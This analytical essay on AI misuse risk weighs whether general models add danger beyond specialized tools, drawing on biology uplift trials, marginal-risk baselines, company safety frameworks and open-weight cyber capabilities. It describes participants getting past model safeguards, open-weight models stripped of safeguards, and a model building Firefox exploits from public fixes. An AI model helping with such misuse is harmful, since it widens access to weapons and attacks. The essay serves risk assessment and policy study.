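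Sandbrink's historical example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology and access to relevant written instructions, but he still failed at a key laboratory step. Sandbrink thinks tailored instructions and help with troubleshooting might have got him through it, though he accepts that the cult's programme failed for other reasons too. If Sandbrink is right, an assistant that explains published instructions could help a struggling user much more than the instructions alone, even when the information is the same.

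Anthropic now classifies its own models in a similar way. A model passes the lower threshold for chemical and biological risk if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It passes the higher threshold if it can replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. The company judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had passed the lower threshold but not the higher.

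The division has become less clear since 2023. According to a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), agents built on language models have beaten the median expert on some design and laboratory-automation tasks, so general systems may be raising the ceiling as well. Sandbrink had already written that language models might help ordinary users operate design tools, or eventually become better designers than the tools themselves. He also thought that design tools could widen access if their designs came to work without laboratory testing. Specialized tools can also be easier to access than general models, because developers often release design tools openly, while a general model may refuse a request.

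### How an uplift trial works

Researchers run uplift trials to find out whether a model widens access. Uplift is how much better people do a task with the model than with what they had before. Researchers recruit people who resemble the group they are worried about and randomly assign each one to work with or without the model. Random assignment should make the two groups alike in other respects, so a large enough difference in results is probably due to the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term for these studies because the word doesn't specify how a study works or exactly what it estimates.

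Most of the public trials recruit beginners, because the worry is about how many people could use AI to cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute took the same approach to cybersecurity when it commissioned RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a randomized trial in which 157 participants stood in for less skilled attackers.

The control group usually gets the internet but no language model. Almost everyone has web access, and an untrained person without a chatbot would presumably start there. This choice also means researchers don't have to pick one specialized tool out of hundreds. Sandbrink describes an exercise that shows why the control group needs at least internet access. Within an hour, students with no scientific training had used chatbots to gather worrying information about dangerous pathogens, but the exercise had no control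 group, so nobody could tell how much of it they would have found with a search engine.

Success can mean a correct answer, a workable plan or a finished physical product. Two studies from February 2026 show that the choice of definition matters a great deal.

### A trial in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a trial by the research group Active Site. The trial recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks modelled a demanding piece of virology, with harmless materials in place of dangerous ones.

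The 76 people in the control group could use search engines, textbooks, YouTube and public databases, and could read forums but not post. The other 77 had all of this plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. Nobody taught either group the techniques. Staff judged whether each sample met a fixed standard, without knowing which group it came from.

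The main measure was completion of all three core tasks. Four people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). On the core task that most people completed, the model group had a higher success rate (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference was just short of statistical significance. The model group also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that a model multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

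So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is good evidence against a huge effect from those models, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

The result still led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat, according to a co-author writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% success with models and 12% without. The co-author also warns that such trials may understate what a model can do in the world, because participants are slow to learn how to use it. Two in five participants with models never uploaded a photograph of their work for advice. Both groups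 named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

### A study at the computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result. Researchers at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between having models and having only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on the coding problems, each under only one of the two conditions.

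Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, and the 2026 review repeats the figure, but this is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high and still a very large gain. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets where the researchers had expert scores. The experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't show that a novice with a chatbot is generally better than an expert who has more time.

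The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On one set, the models averaged 49% and the novices 25%. Many participants would have improved their scores by copying the model's answer. About 90% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

### Why the results differ

The difference in tasks probably explains most of the gap. Better models can't explain it, because both studies relied mainly on models from the first half of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. A good answer from the model is the finished product when the task is done at a computer, but in a laboratory it is an instruction, and the novice has to carry it out by hand, notice when something has gone wrong and keep going for weeks.

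A November 2026 reanalysis makes it harder to believe that hands-on skill is the real barrier, which many people took the laboratory result to prove. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) used the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models to examine a step that takes no manual skill, choosing which of the supplied materials to combine. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly, of whom only 12 (21%) finished the task. But many of the 56 had requested right and wrong materials together and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had combined the right materials in the right way, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%.

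Some of those who chose wrongly would have failed in the lab anyway, so 41% is an upper estimate. Even so, much of what looked like poor laboratory technique was the result of bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, and expect that a trial with newer models could find greater uplift. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. This is their judgement as experienced scientists, not a trial result.

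Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports similar evidence from the AI Security Institute. Models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol as they were with the internet alone. The institute also found that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but that finding is less informative without the number who would have succeeded with a search engine.

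### A control group with the specialized tool

All of these comparisons are between a model and web search. No published trial appears to have directly compared a model with a specialized tool, which is the comparison the argument is about. Participants in the Active Site control group could look things up in public databases, but nobody gave them a specialized tool and showed them how to use it.

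Such a trial would need three groups of novices: one with the web alone, one with the web and the tool, and one with the web and the model. Existing trials estimate the difference in success rate between the model group and the web-only group, but Premise 2 depends on the difference between the model group and the tool group.

If novices can't get anything out of the tool, t equals w and the existing trials correctly measure what the model adds. If the tool is easy to use, the trials overstate it. In the computer-based study, the rates were 5% without the model and 17% with it. If novices can't operate the tool, the model adds 12 percentage points. If the tool gets them to 15%, the model adds only two, and premise 2 nearly holds.

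For one set of problems in that study, the researchers gave every participant the published paper on which the problems were based. The group without models scored 58% and the group with them 53%, which is no real difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper removed the need to search, which is where a model would have helped most. The evidence is weak because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer. But the result is what we would expect if a model's advantage over the web shrinks once people have the right specialized resource.

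The practical obstacles to such a test don't look serious. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others had in eight. The pilot doesn't test the comparison argument, because Opus 4.6 is also a general system, but a version that replaced it with a specialized tool would.

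A trial of that kind should also include experts, who are harder to recruit. The Active Site trial, which used novices, cost $1.9 million, and its co-author at METR thinks trials with teams of experts are necessary but substantially more difficult.

### A thousand experts and a million novices

An invented example shows how much the number of users can matter. Suppose that 1,000 experts can operate a specialized tool and that half of those who try to do harm with it succeed. A general system is slightly worse, with a success rate of 40%, but a million people can use it. In both groups, one person in 10,000 wants to do harm. The expected number of successes is

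users × share with intent × success rate.

| | Users | Expected attempts | Success rate | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts with the tool | 1,000 | 0.1 | 50% | 0.05 |
| Novices with the general system | 1,000,000 | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Novices who almost always fail | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% | 0.01 |

In the second row, the general system produces 800 times as many successes as the tool, despite being worse at the task. Someone comparing only success rates would have called the system safer. In the third row, novices succeed once in 10,000 attempts, and the tool produces five times as many successes as the system. The two produce the same number when novices succeed once in 2,000 attempts. This break-even point doesn't depend on how common intent is, as long as it is equally common in both groups.

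Real projects have many stages, which is why a novice's chances could be so low. Four independent stages with a 10% chance each give an overall chance of one in 10,000, as in the third row. The same arithmetic makes small improvements dangerous. If a model multiplied the chance at every stage by 1.42, the pooled estimate from the laboratory trial, the overall chance would be about four times as high. Expected successes among novices would rise from 0.01 to 0.04, almost as many as among experts. At 15% per stage, novices would have more expected successes than experts. The trial doesn't show the true figures, because it left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and its participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project.

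Intent may change too. Sandbrink points out that if AI assistants make a feat look achievable, more people may attempt it. Vetting has the opposite effect because it reduces the number of users. The example also counts every success as equally bad, which leaves out the maximum damage possible. If an expert with the tool could do a thousand times as much damage as a novice, the tool would be more dangerous even in the second row.

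People who forecast these risks don't expect them to rise in proportion to uplift. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a finding of fivefold uplift in a future laboratory trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

The example also leaves out everyone between the novice and the expert. The 2026 review suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If 50,000 such people had the general system and 2% of their attempts succeeded, the expected number of successes would be 0.1, twice the experts' figure, even if every novice failed. Neither of the February 2026 studies recruited people with substantial laboratory experience, so we can't use them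 to judge whether 2% is roughly right.

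## Is the risk from existing tools an acceptable baseline?

Even if a fuzzer finds the same flaws as a language model, and the same people can run it for the same money, the comparison is reassuring only if Premise 3 is true, that is, if the world with the fuzzer was already safe enough.

### What marginal risk measures

Marginal risk is the risk with a system available minus the risk at a baseline. In the comparison argument, the baseline is the world that already has the specialized tool, but researchers can choose others. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, the total risk. Catastrophes are rare, so there is little data for estimating how likely one is. Nobody knows the chance that a terrorist group will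 make a biological weapon next year, but researchers can run an uplift trial to estimate how many more novices finish a laboratory task with a model than without one.

The main reason to insist on a baseline is that almost every useful technology looks dangerous without one. Search engines and chemistry textbooks, for example, have both helped people do harm. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Stanford HAI, 2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, describes a study that lacked a baseline. In October 2023, researchers at MIT reported on what a malicious user could learn about pandemic pathogens from an open-weight model, meaning one that anybody can download and run. They recommended that developers stop releasing such models, but they hadn't checked how much of the same information was already on the internet. In studies by RAND and OpenAI that made this comparison,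 people with language models did not do significantly better than people with the internet alone. Those studies used models from 2023, and trials with later models have given more mixed results.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a six-step framework to prevent this kind of mistake. Researchers first name the threat and who poses it, since a lone criminal and an intelligence agency need different kinds of help. They then estimate the existing risk and describe the existing defences. For fraudulent emails, these defences include scanning by email providers and operating system warnings about malicious software. After that, the researchers estimate how much risk an open model adds, compared both with older technology such as web search and with models whose developers control access. Finally, they assess how easily people could strengthen the defences, and list their own uncertainties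 and assumptions.

Using this framework in early 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues judged that open models added little risk through the automated discovery of software flaws, but considerable risk through fake sexual images of real people. They saw no easy defence against those images. They also warned that a marginal risk that is low today may not stay low, because both models and defences change.

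AI companies have adopted the same way of thinking. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) says that companies' special safety policies for their most advanced models are most valuable where a model is more than a "similarly effective alternative to existing tools", such as search engines. The possible harm should also be severe, credible, and either sudden or hard to reverse. This is a sensible way to decide where a safety team should spend its time. But a risk can fail the test because the existing tools are already very dangerous, so failing it doesn't make a risk acceptable.

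### Replacing a tool and adding to it

Other industries also compare new systems with old ones. The GAMAB principle in European transport regulation, named from the French for "globally at least as good", requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the state of the art. American nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal when they considered how much risk to accept. For AI systems that replace an existing process, *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing the two directly when nobody can establish the right answers to test either against.

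These precedents support the comparison argument less than they seem to, because in each the new system replaces the old one. If a new signalling system is as safe as the one it replaces, the railway is as safe as before. But a language model leaves the fuzzer available, so attackers can use both.

Let R(old) be the risk from the tool alone and R(new) the risk from the general system alone. If the system replaces the tool, the total risk is R(new), which is no higher than before as long as the system is no worse than the tool. If the system is added alongside the tool, the total can be as high as R(old) + R(new), which is twice R(old) if the two are equally dangerous. The total then stays near R(old) only if the people who misuse the system would otherwise have done the same harm with the tool. Premises 1 and 2 are supposed to establish that they would have, and the rule "at least as good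 as the old one" is not a substitute for those premises.

Chen and colleagues also mention that outcome data is often missing for long-standing systems that people deem safe by convention. The same is true of many specialized tools. Where regulators have decided what risk is acceptable, they have often set a numerical limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from nuclear power and aviation. For British nuclear power, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For American aircraft, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. There is no comparable figure for fuzzers or synthesis planners, and someone who calls the risk from such a tool acceptable usually means that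 people have got used to it.

### A baseline that moves

The baseline can also change from one assessment to the next. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) distinguish two baselines that developers often confuse. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available.

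The choice of baseline can decide whether a new model looks safe. Suppose the yearly risk of some disaster was 1% before modern AI, is 3% with today's models, and would be 3.1% with one more. The new model looks harmless against the post-AI baseline because it adds only 0.1 percentage points, but the world with that model carries 2.1 points more risk than the pre-AI baseline. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found their choice of baseline inconsistent. They warn that under a post-AI baseline every model may appear safe while the risk from all of them together becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep".

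The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 1%, and a rule allows each release to add up to a tenth of the risk left by the release before it. If every release uses its full allowance, the risk after n releases is

R(n) = 1% × 1.1^n.

| Releases | Yearly risk | Added by the latest release (percentage points) | Added since the start (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
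| 2 | 1.21% | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 1.61% | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 2.59% | 0.24 | 1.59 |
| 20 | 6.73% | 0.61 | 5.73 |

All twenty releases pass, though the second would have failed if the rule had compared it with the original 1%. If six companies each made two releases a year, the risk would reach 3.1% within a year. A stricter limit for each release doesn't solve the problem, because developers can release smaller improvements more often. A hundred releases that each raise the risk by a hundredth of its previous level would take it from 1% to 2.7%.

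The example assumes that nothing lowers the risk between releases. If defenders removed a little over 9% of the risk after each release, it would return to 1% before the next one. Whether small increases accumulate therefore depends on how fast defences improve.

Koessler and colleagues argue that an increase in risk should be stated in absolute terms rather than as a percentage of the existing risk. They point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. If heart attacks kill 100,000 people a year in a country and sharks kill one, the first rise means 5,000 more deaths a year and the second means one more every twenty years.

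The rule in the table has the same defect. Because its limit is a fraction of the current risk, it allows larger increases as that risk grows, and by the tenth release the allowance has more than doubled. A fixed allowance of 0.1 percentage points per release would be better, but ten releases would still double the risk, from 1% to 2%. Only a limit on the total risk prevents that. American regulators of rocket launches adopted this kind of limit when they replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, such as falling debris, with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. Koessler and colleagues report that the purpose was to simplify licensing, but a combined limit also stops anyone from passing by dividing a large risk into small ones.

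One good argument for the moving baseline is that if a dangerous model is already free to download, a company still using a 2023 baseline will overestimate how much it can achieve by withholding its own. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a permanently fixed standard could handicap careful developers while others ignored it, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. These are fair points about a single company's decision, but a government deciding whether AI as a whole has made the world too dangerous needs the pre-AI baseline. Alaga and Chen ask developers to state which baseline they use and to prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Publishing the risk measured against each baseline would make the two results much harder to confuse.

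### Competitors as the baseline

Williams and colleagues examined companies that compare their models with their competitors' models. Of thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, at least six referred to such a comparison, directly or by implication.

| Company | Comparison in its 2025 framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Used a fixed 2023 baseline for initial tests, but might lower its safeguards if another developer passed the same danger threshold without equivalent ones |
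| OpenAI | Might adjust its safeguards if another developer released an equally dangerous system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | Might adjust its security if publicly available models had similar capabilities and weaker security |
| Meta | Considered whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |
| Microsoft | Compared its models with available tools and information, including open-weight models |
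| Amazon | Compared its models with public research and existing tools, such as internet search |

Anthropic wrote that once another developer had passed a threshold without proper safeguards, Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. OpenAI wrote that such a developer would limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could achieve. Both companies used the comparison argument, with a rival's model in place of the specialized tool.

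Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can establish the facts the argument depends on. A company would have to know that the rival model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards, but rivals keep many of those details secret. Companies have trouble assessing even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them.

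Even with perfect information, the total risk from misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely. The same conditions apply to a specialized tool. For example, an attacker who has never heard of the tool gets no help from it.

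For accidents, the argument is even weaker, because harm grows with the number of users. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous health advice in one conversation in a million and has 100 million conversations a month. If a second chatbot with the same error rate has as many conversations, all with people new to chatbots, the number of people who get dangerous advice rises from 100 a month to 200.

Other industries rarely accept this reasoning. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. Their nearest precedent is in biology, where people may consider the added risk low if one more laboratory starts work on a virus that several others already study. But those laboratories all operate under strict regulation, which makes it more plausible that the existing risk is acceptable.

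The companies anticipated part of the criticism. OpenAI promised to lower its safeguards only if it could confirm the rival's conduct, judged that the total risk would not rise meaningfully, and announced the change. It also promised to remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic made a similar promise and said it would press the American government to act. These conditions would slow a decline in standards but might not stop it. Suppose safeguards were scored out of ten. If one developer dropped from eight to three, every other developer could drop to four and still keep a promise to be more protective than the worst. Williams and colleagues describe this as a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible company sets the standard for the rest.

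### When the tool is dangerous too

The specialized tool in the comparison can itself be unsafe. In 2022, researchers took machine-learning software for drug discovery, which normally avoids molecules it predicts will be toxic, and made it favor them instead. *The Sarin shortcut* (Jogalekar, 2025), an opinion article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that the software proposed more than 40,000 molecules related to a known nerve agent. These were only designs, so someone would have to make the molecules before they could hurt anyone, and their toxicity was predicted rather than measured. Still, the experiment showed that software built for a single, beneficial task needed only a small change to serve the opposite purpose.

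Suppose a general system learns to propose toxic molecules as well as drug-discovery software does. The software's existing ability might show that the general system adds little, but it would be an odd reason to worry less. Jogalekar notes that software vendors can't see how their customers use such tools, and thinks AI and off-the-shelf chemistry software together make an attack "marginally but consequentially more probable". A small increase in probability can matter a great deal when the harm is severe enough, which is another reason to state the increase in absolute terms.

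Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a malicious expert who wants a new biological weapon needs a model that is good at biology, whether or not it can also write poetry. Because AI has advanced unevenly, Transformer expects the first risks to society as a whole to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere. If so, the existence of a specialized tool may be a reason to worry about both the tool and the general system.

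Marginal risk can completely hide the risk from existing tools. Suppose either of two systems would be enough for a group to carry out some attack. The yearly risk is 0.1% with neither system available and 2% with one or both, so the second system adds no marginal risk.

| Systems available | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1% |
| Specialized tool only | 2% |
| General system only | 2% |
| Both | 2% |

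Each system adds no risk when the baseline already includes the other, but together they add 1.9 percentage points. Each owner could truthfully say that withdrawing their system alone would make no difference, and the risk would stay at 2% as long as both kept their systems available for that reason.

Williams and colleagues illustrate this problem with a worker who spends time in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable for failing to protect the worker. Meta's 2025 framework took the opposite approach, under which a model met its critical threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, this definition would exempt two equally dangerous models, because each could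 cause the catastrophe without the other. Williams and colleagues note, however, that it was unclear how Meta applied the definition in practice.

A defender of the comparison argument can reply that restricting the general system is pointless while the tool remains available. That is often correct, particularly if thousands of people have already downloaded the tool. But it is an argument about which remedy to choose, not about whether the existing risk is acceptable. If a government can still control the tool, it has a reason to control both systems. If it can't, it can spend money on defences that work against either.

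### Time to adapt

Fuzzers seem to be a much better example of a tool whose risk people have accepted. But they have been around for a long time, and software developers have spent much of that time adapting to them.

Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, gave his students the first fuzzing assignment in 1988, after noise on a telephone line had crashed programs he was using. In 1990 he and two of the students reported that random input could crash between a quarter and a third of the basic programs on every version of Unix they tested. When Miller's group repeated the experiment in 1995, many of the reported bugs were still there. Fuzzers became much more powerful after 2013, when Michał Zalewski released American Fuzzy Lop, which tracks which parts of a program each input reaches and builds new inputs from those that reach new parts. Google launched OSS-Fuzz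 in 2016. Meanwhile, browser makers had put risky code in sandboxes, which limit the damage when an attacker takes over part of a program.

OSS-Fuzz came 28 years after Miller's assignment. Because early fuzzers were crude, the three years between American Fuzzy Lop and OSS-Fuzz may be a fairer measure of how long defenders took to adapt. Either way, developers now run fuzzers on much of their own code before attackers do, which is a large part of why so few people worry about a free fuzzer. The fact that we live safely with fuzzers therefore reflects years of adaptation as well as the fuzzers themselves. It would support the same conclusion about language models only if defenders had similar time to prepare for them.

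Defenders seem to have much less time. When a company restricts access to a powerful model, they have only until a comparable open-weight model appears. After that, anyone can run the model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put this delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short security tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released nearly seven months before it.

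The research group Epoch AI reached a similar figure in October 2026. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so the two results don't show that the gap has widened again.

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos shows what defenders can do with such a head start. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write that Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 arrived, about five months after Mythos. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until it is repaired, and the public ledger that Garrity reviewed listed about ten unresolved reports for every flaw fixed in the first five months. At that pace, developers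 would need more than four years to clear the backlog. The pace will probably improve, since models can also write repairs. Mozilla has repaired flaws much faster, but it has a large security team, while many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers.

Security fixes can also help attackers, because an open-source project often publishes a fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this without expert help. It built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between mid-September and late October, each in under two days and for about $1,000 of computing. It failed against Chrome, on which the researchers spent about $100,000. Ament and colleagues don't claim to know how open-weight models will change the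 overall balance between attackers and defenders. But both browsers now ship updates weekly, so an attack that takes two days to build can be ready well before the next update.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early October 2026 that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had been open-weight in April. He expected more security incidents, but thought the result would look more like an acceleration of existing risk than a step change. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, which some people called "Black October", followed later that month. In Lambert (2026), *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, he largely stood by his view, but said he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He also pointed out that an attacker who has found a flaw must still complete several steps before doing any harm.

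Lambert may well be right that open-weight models have not changed the kind of risk people face, but a change in speed could be enough to undermine premise 3. If the risk from older tools was acceptable because developers could repair flaws about as fast as attackers found them, a system that speeds up attacks more than repairs would make the risk unacceptable, even if every attack were of a familiar type.

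Defences against chemical weapons adapt more slowly than software does. Governments control dangerous chemicals partly through lists that they update by international agreement, and Jogalekar notes that 27 months passed between the first use of one new type of nerve agent and its addition to the main list. The estimates from Epoch AI and AISI apply only to cybersecurity, and the lag in chemistry could be longer or shorter. But even if the lag were three times as long as Epoch AI's figure, open-weight models would catch up in less than 27 months.

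## Transfer: what skill in mathematics says about other skills

Very few theorems are useful for committing crimes, and computers have done algebra faster than people for decades. The comparison argument therefore seems to apply almost as well to a language model that proves a famous conjecture as to a pocket calculator.

But people who find such a result alarming usually suspect that a model able to prove the theorem can also do other difficult things, such as breaking into software. If they are right, that would undermine premise 4, which holds that the general system's skill adds risk only through the task itself. Whether they are right depends on transfer, the carrying over of skill or conduct from one kind of task to another.

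### Two claims about transfer

"Skill in mathematics transfers" can mean that training a system on mathematics makes it better at something else. Researchers can test this causal claim by training one copy of a model on mathematics and comparing it with a copy without that training. The phrase can also mean that a system which succeeds at mathematics is more likely than other systems to succeed at something else. This evidential claim can be true even if the mathematical training did nothing for the other skill.

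A model's skill in mathematics may predict its other skills without having caused them, because a company that spends more on computing and data usually gets a model that is better at nearly everything. Similarly, students who do well in Latin often do well in chemistry. Learning Latin verbs probably doesn't help with chemistry, but a diligent student at a good school will tend to get high marks in both, so a university that sees only the Latin mark can still use it to predict the chemistry mark.

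If training in mathematics also makes a model better at hacking, the training has added risk by another route, and D(other) is above zero. If skill in mathematics only predicts skill at hacking, the proof has added no risk, since the model was just as dangerous before it produced the proof, but observers should revise their estimate of how dangerous it is. News of a mathematical skill can therefore be relevant to assessing risk even when the skill itself adds none.

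### How far one success should move an estimate

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new system can do task B, which is dangerous and which nobody has tested yet. Based on earlier systems, the evaluator puts the chance at 20%. Then the system succeeds at task A, proving a hard theorem. The evaluator believes that systems that can do B succeed at A 90% of the time, and that systems that can't do B succeed 30% of the time. These numbers are all invented.

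Out of 1,000 such systems, 200 can do B, and 180 of those succeed at A. The other 800 can't do B, but 240 of them succeed at A anyway. That makes 420 successes, of which 180 come from systems that can do B:

P(B given A) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 43%.

The estimate has roughly doubled, though it is still more likely than not that the system can't do B. If the system had failed at A, the estimate would have dropped to about 3%.

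Now let task A be multiplication and the system a calculator. Every working calculator multiplies correctly, so success is equally likely whether or not the device can do B, and the estimate stays where it began, at 20%. (Nobody would really start at 20% for a calculator, but the starting point makes no difference here.)

The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of success at A for systems that can do B divided by the chance for systems that can't.

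| Case | Estimate before | Success at A if the system can do B | Success at A if it can't | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard theorem, untested skill | 20% | 90% | 30% | 3 | 43% |
| Calculator | 20% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% |
| Test that nearly every model passes | 20% | 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 21% |
| Hard theorem, skill already well established | 90% | 90% | 30% | 3 | 96% |

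The third row shows why a mathematical benchmark loses its value as evidence once most models do well on it. In the last row the ratio is still 3, but the evaluator was already nearly sure.

Applying the ratio of 3 again for every new theorem would also be a mistake. A system that has proved one hard theorem will probably prove another whether or not it can do B, so the ratio for the second proof is much closer to 1. Multiplying by 3 twice would raise the estimate to 69%, which is far too high if the second success was almost certain anyway.

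The 90% and 30% figures are hard to estimate. They depend largely on how the system came to succeed, and systems that succeed in mathematics range from programs that can do nothing else to models that can do almost any kind of office work.

### Programs built for mathematics

A computer algebra program manipulates formulas using rules that programmers wrote. It can factor an enormous polynomial or find an integral that would take a person days. Someone must turn a problem from outside mathematics into formulas before the program can work on it.

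A SAT solver takes a logical formula with true-or-false variables and searches for values that make the formula true, or proves that none exist. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one to settle an old question about colouring the whole numbers, with a proof that filled about 200 terabytes. Engineers use the same kind of program to check chip designs, and security researchers use it to find inputs that would put software into a particular state. SAT solvers are useful far beyond mathematics, but only after a person or another program has encoded the problem as a formula. The colouring proof gave security researchers no reason to think that solvers had become better at finding problems to encode.

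Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, announced in January 2024, solved 25 of 30 geometry problems taken from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It paired a rule-based deduction engine with a language model that proposed extra points and lines to draw. The researchers trained that model from scratch on about 100 million artificial geometry examples, with no ordinary English or computer code.

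In July 2024, the company's AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry together solved four of that year's six Olympiad problems. They scored 28 points out of 42, which is silver-medal standard. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People had to translate the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days.

AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof were as strong as very gifted teenagers at a contest that demands ingenuity. But someone who feared that they might write malicious software could be reassured just by learning how they worked. AlphaGeometry's only output was geometry and AlphaProof's was Lean, so their medals were almost no evidence for or against any skill outside mathematics (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

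### General models that do mathematics

A year later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, which was enough for a gold medal. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contest's time limit. OpenAI described its entry as a general reasoning model. Google DeepMind's entry, a version of Gemini, was also a general model, but the company had given it extra training in proving theorems and a collection of worked solutions. Gemini's success is slightly weaker evidence about its other skills, because some of that success came from preparation for mathematics.

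By 2026, the same models were on sale for ordinary work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Customers use the same model to fill in online forms, update customer records and build websites.

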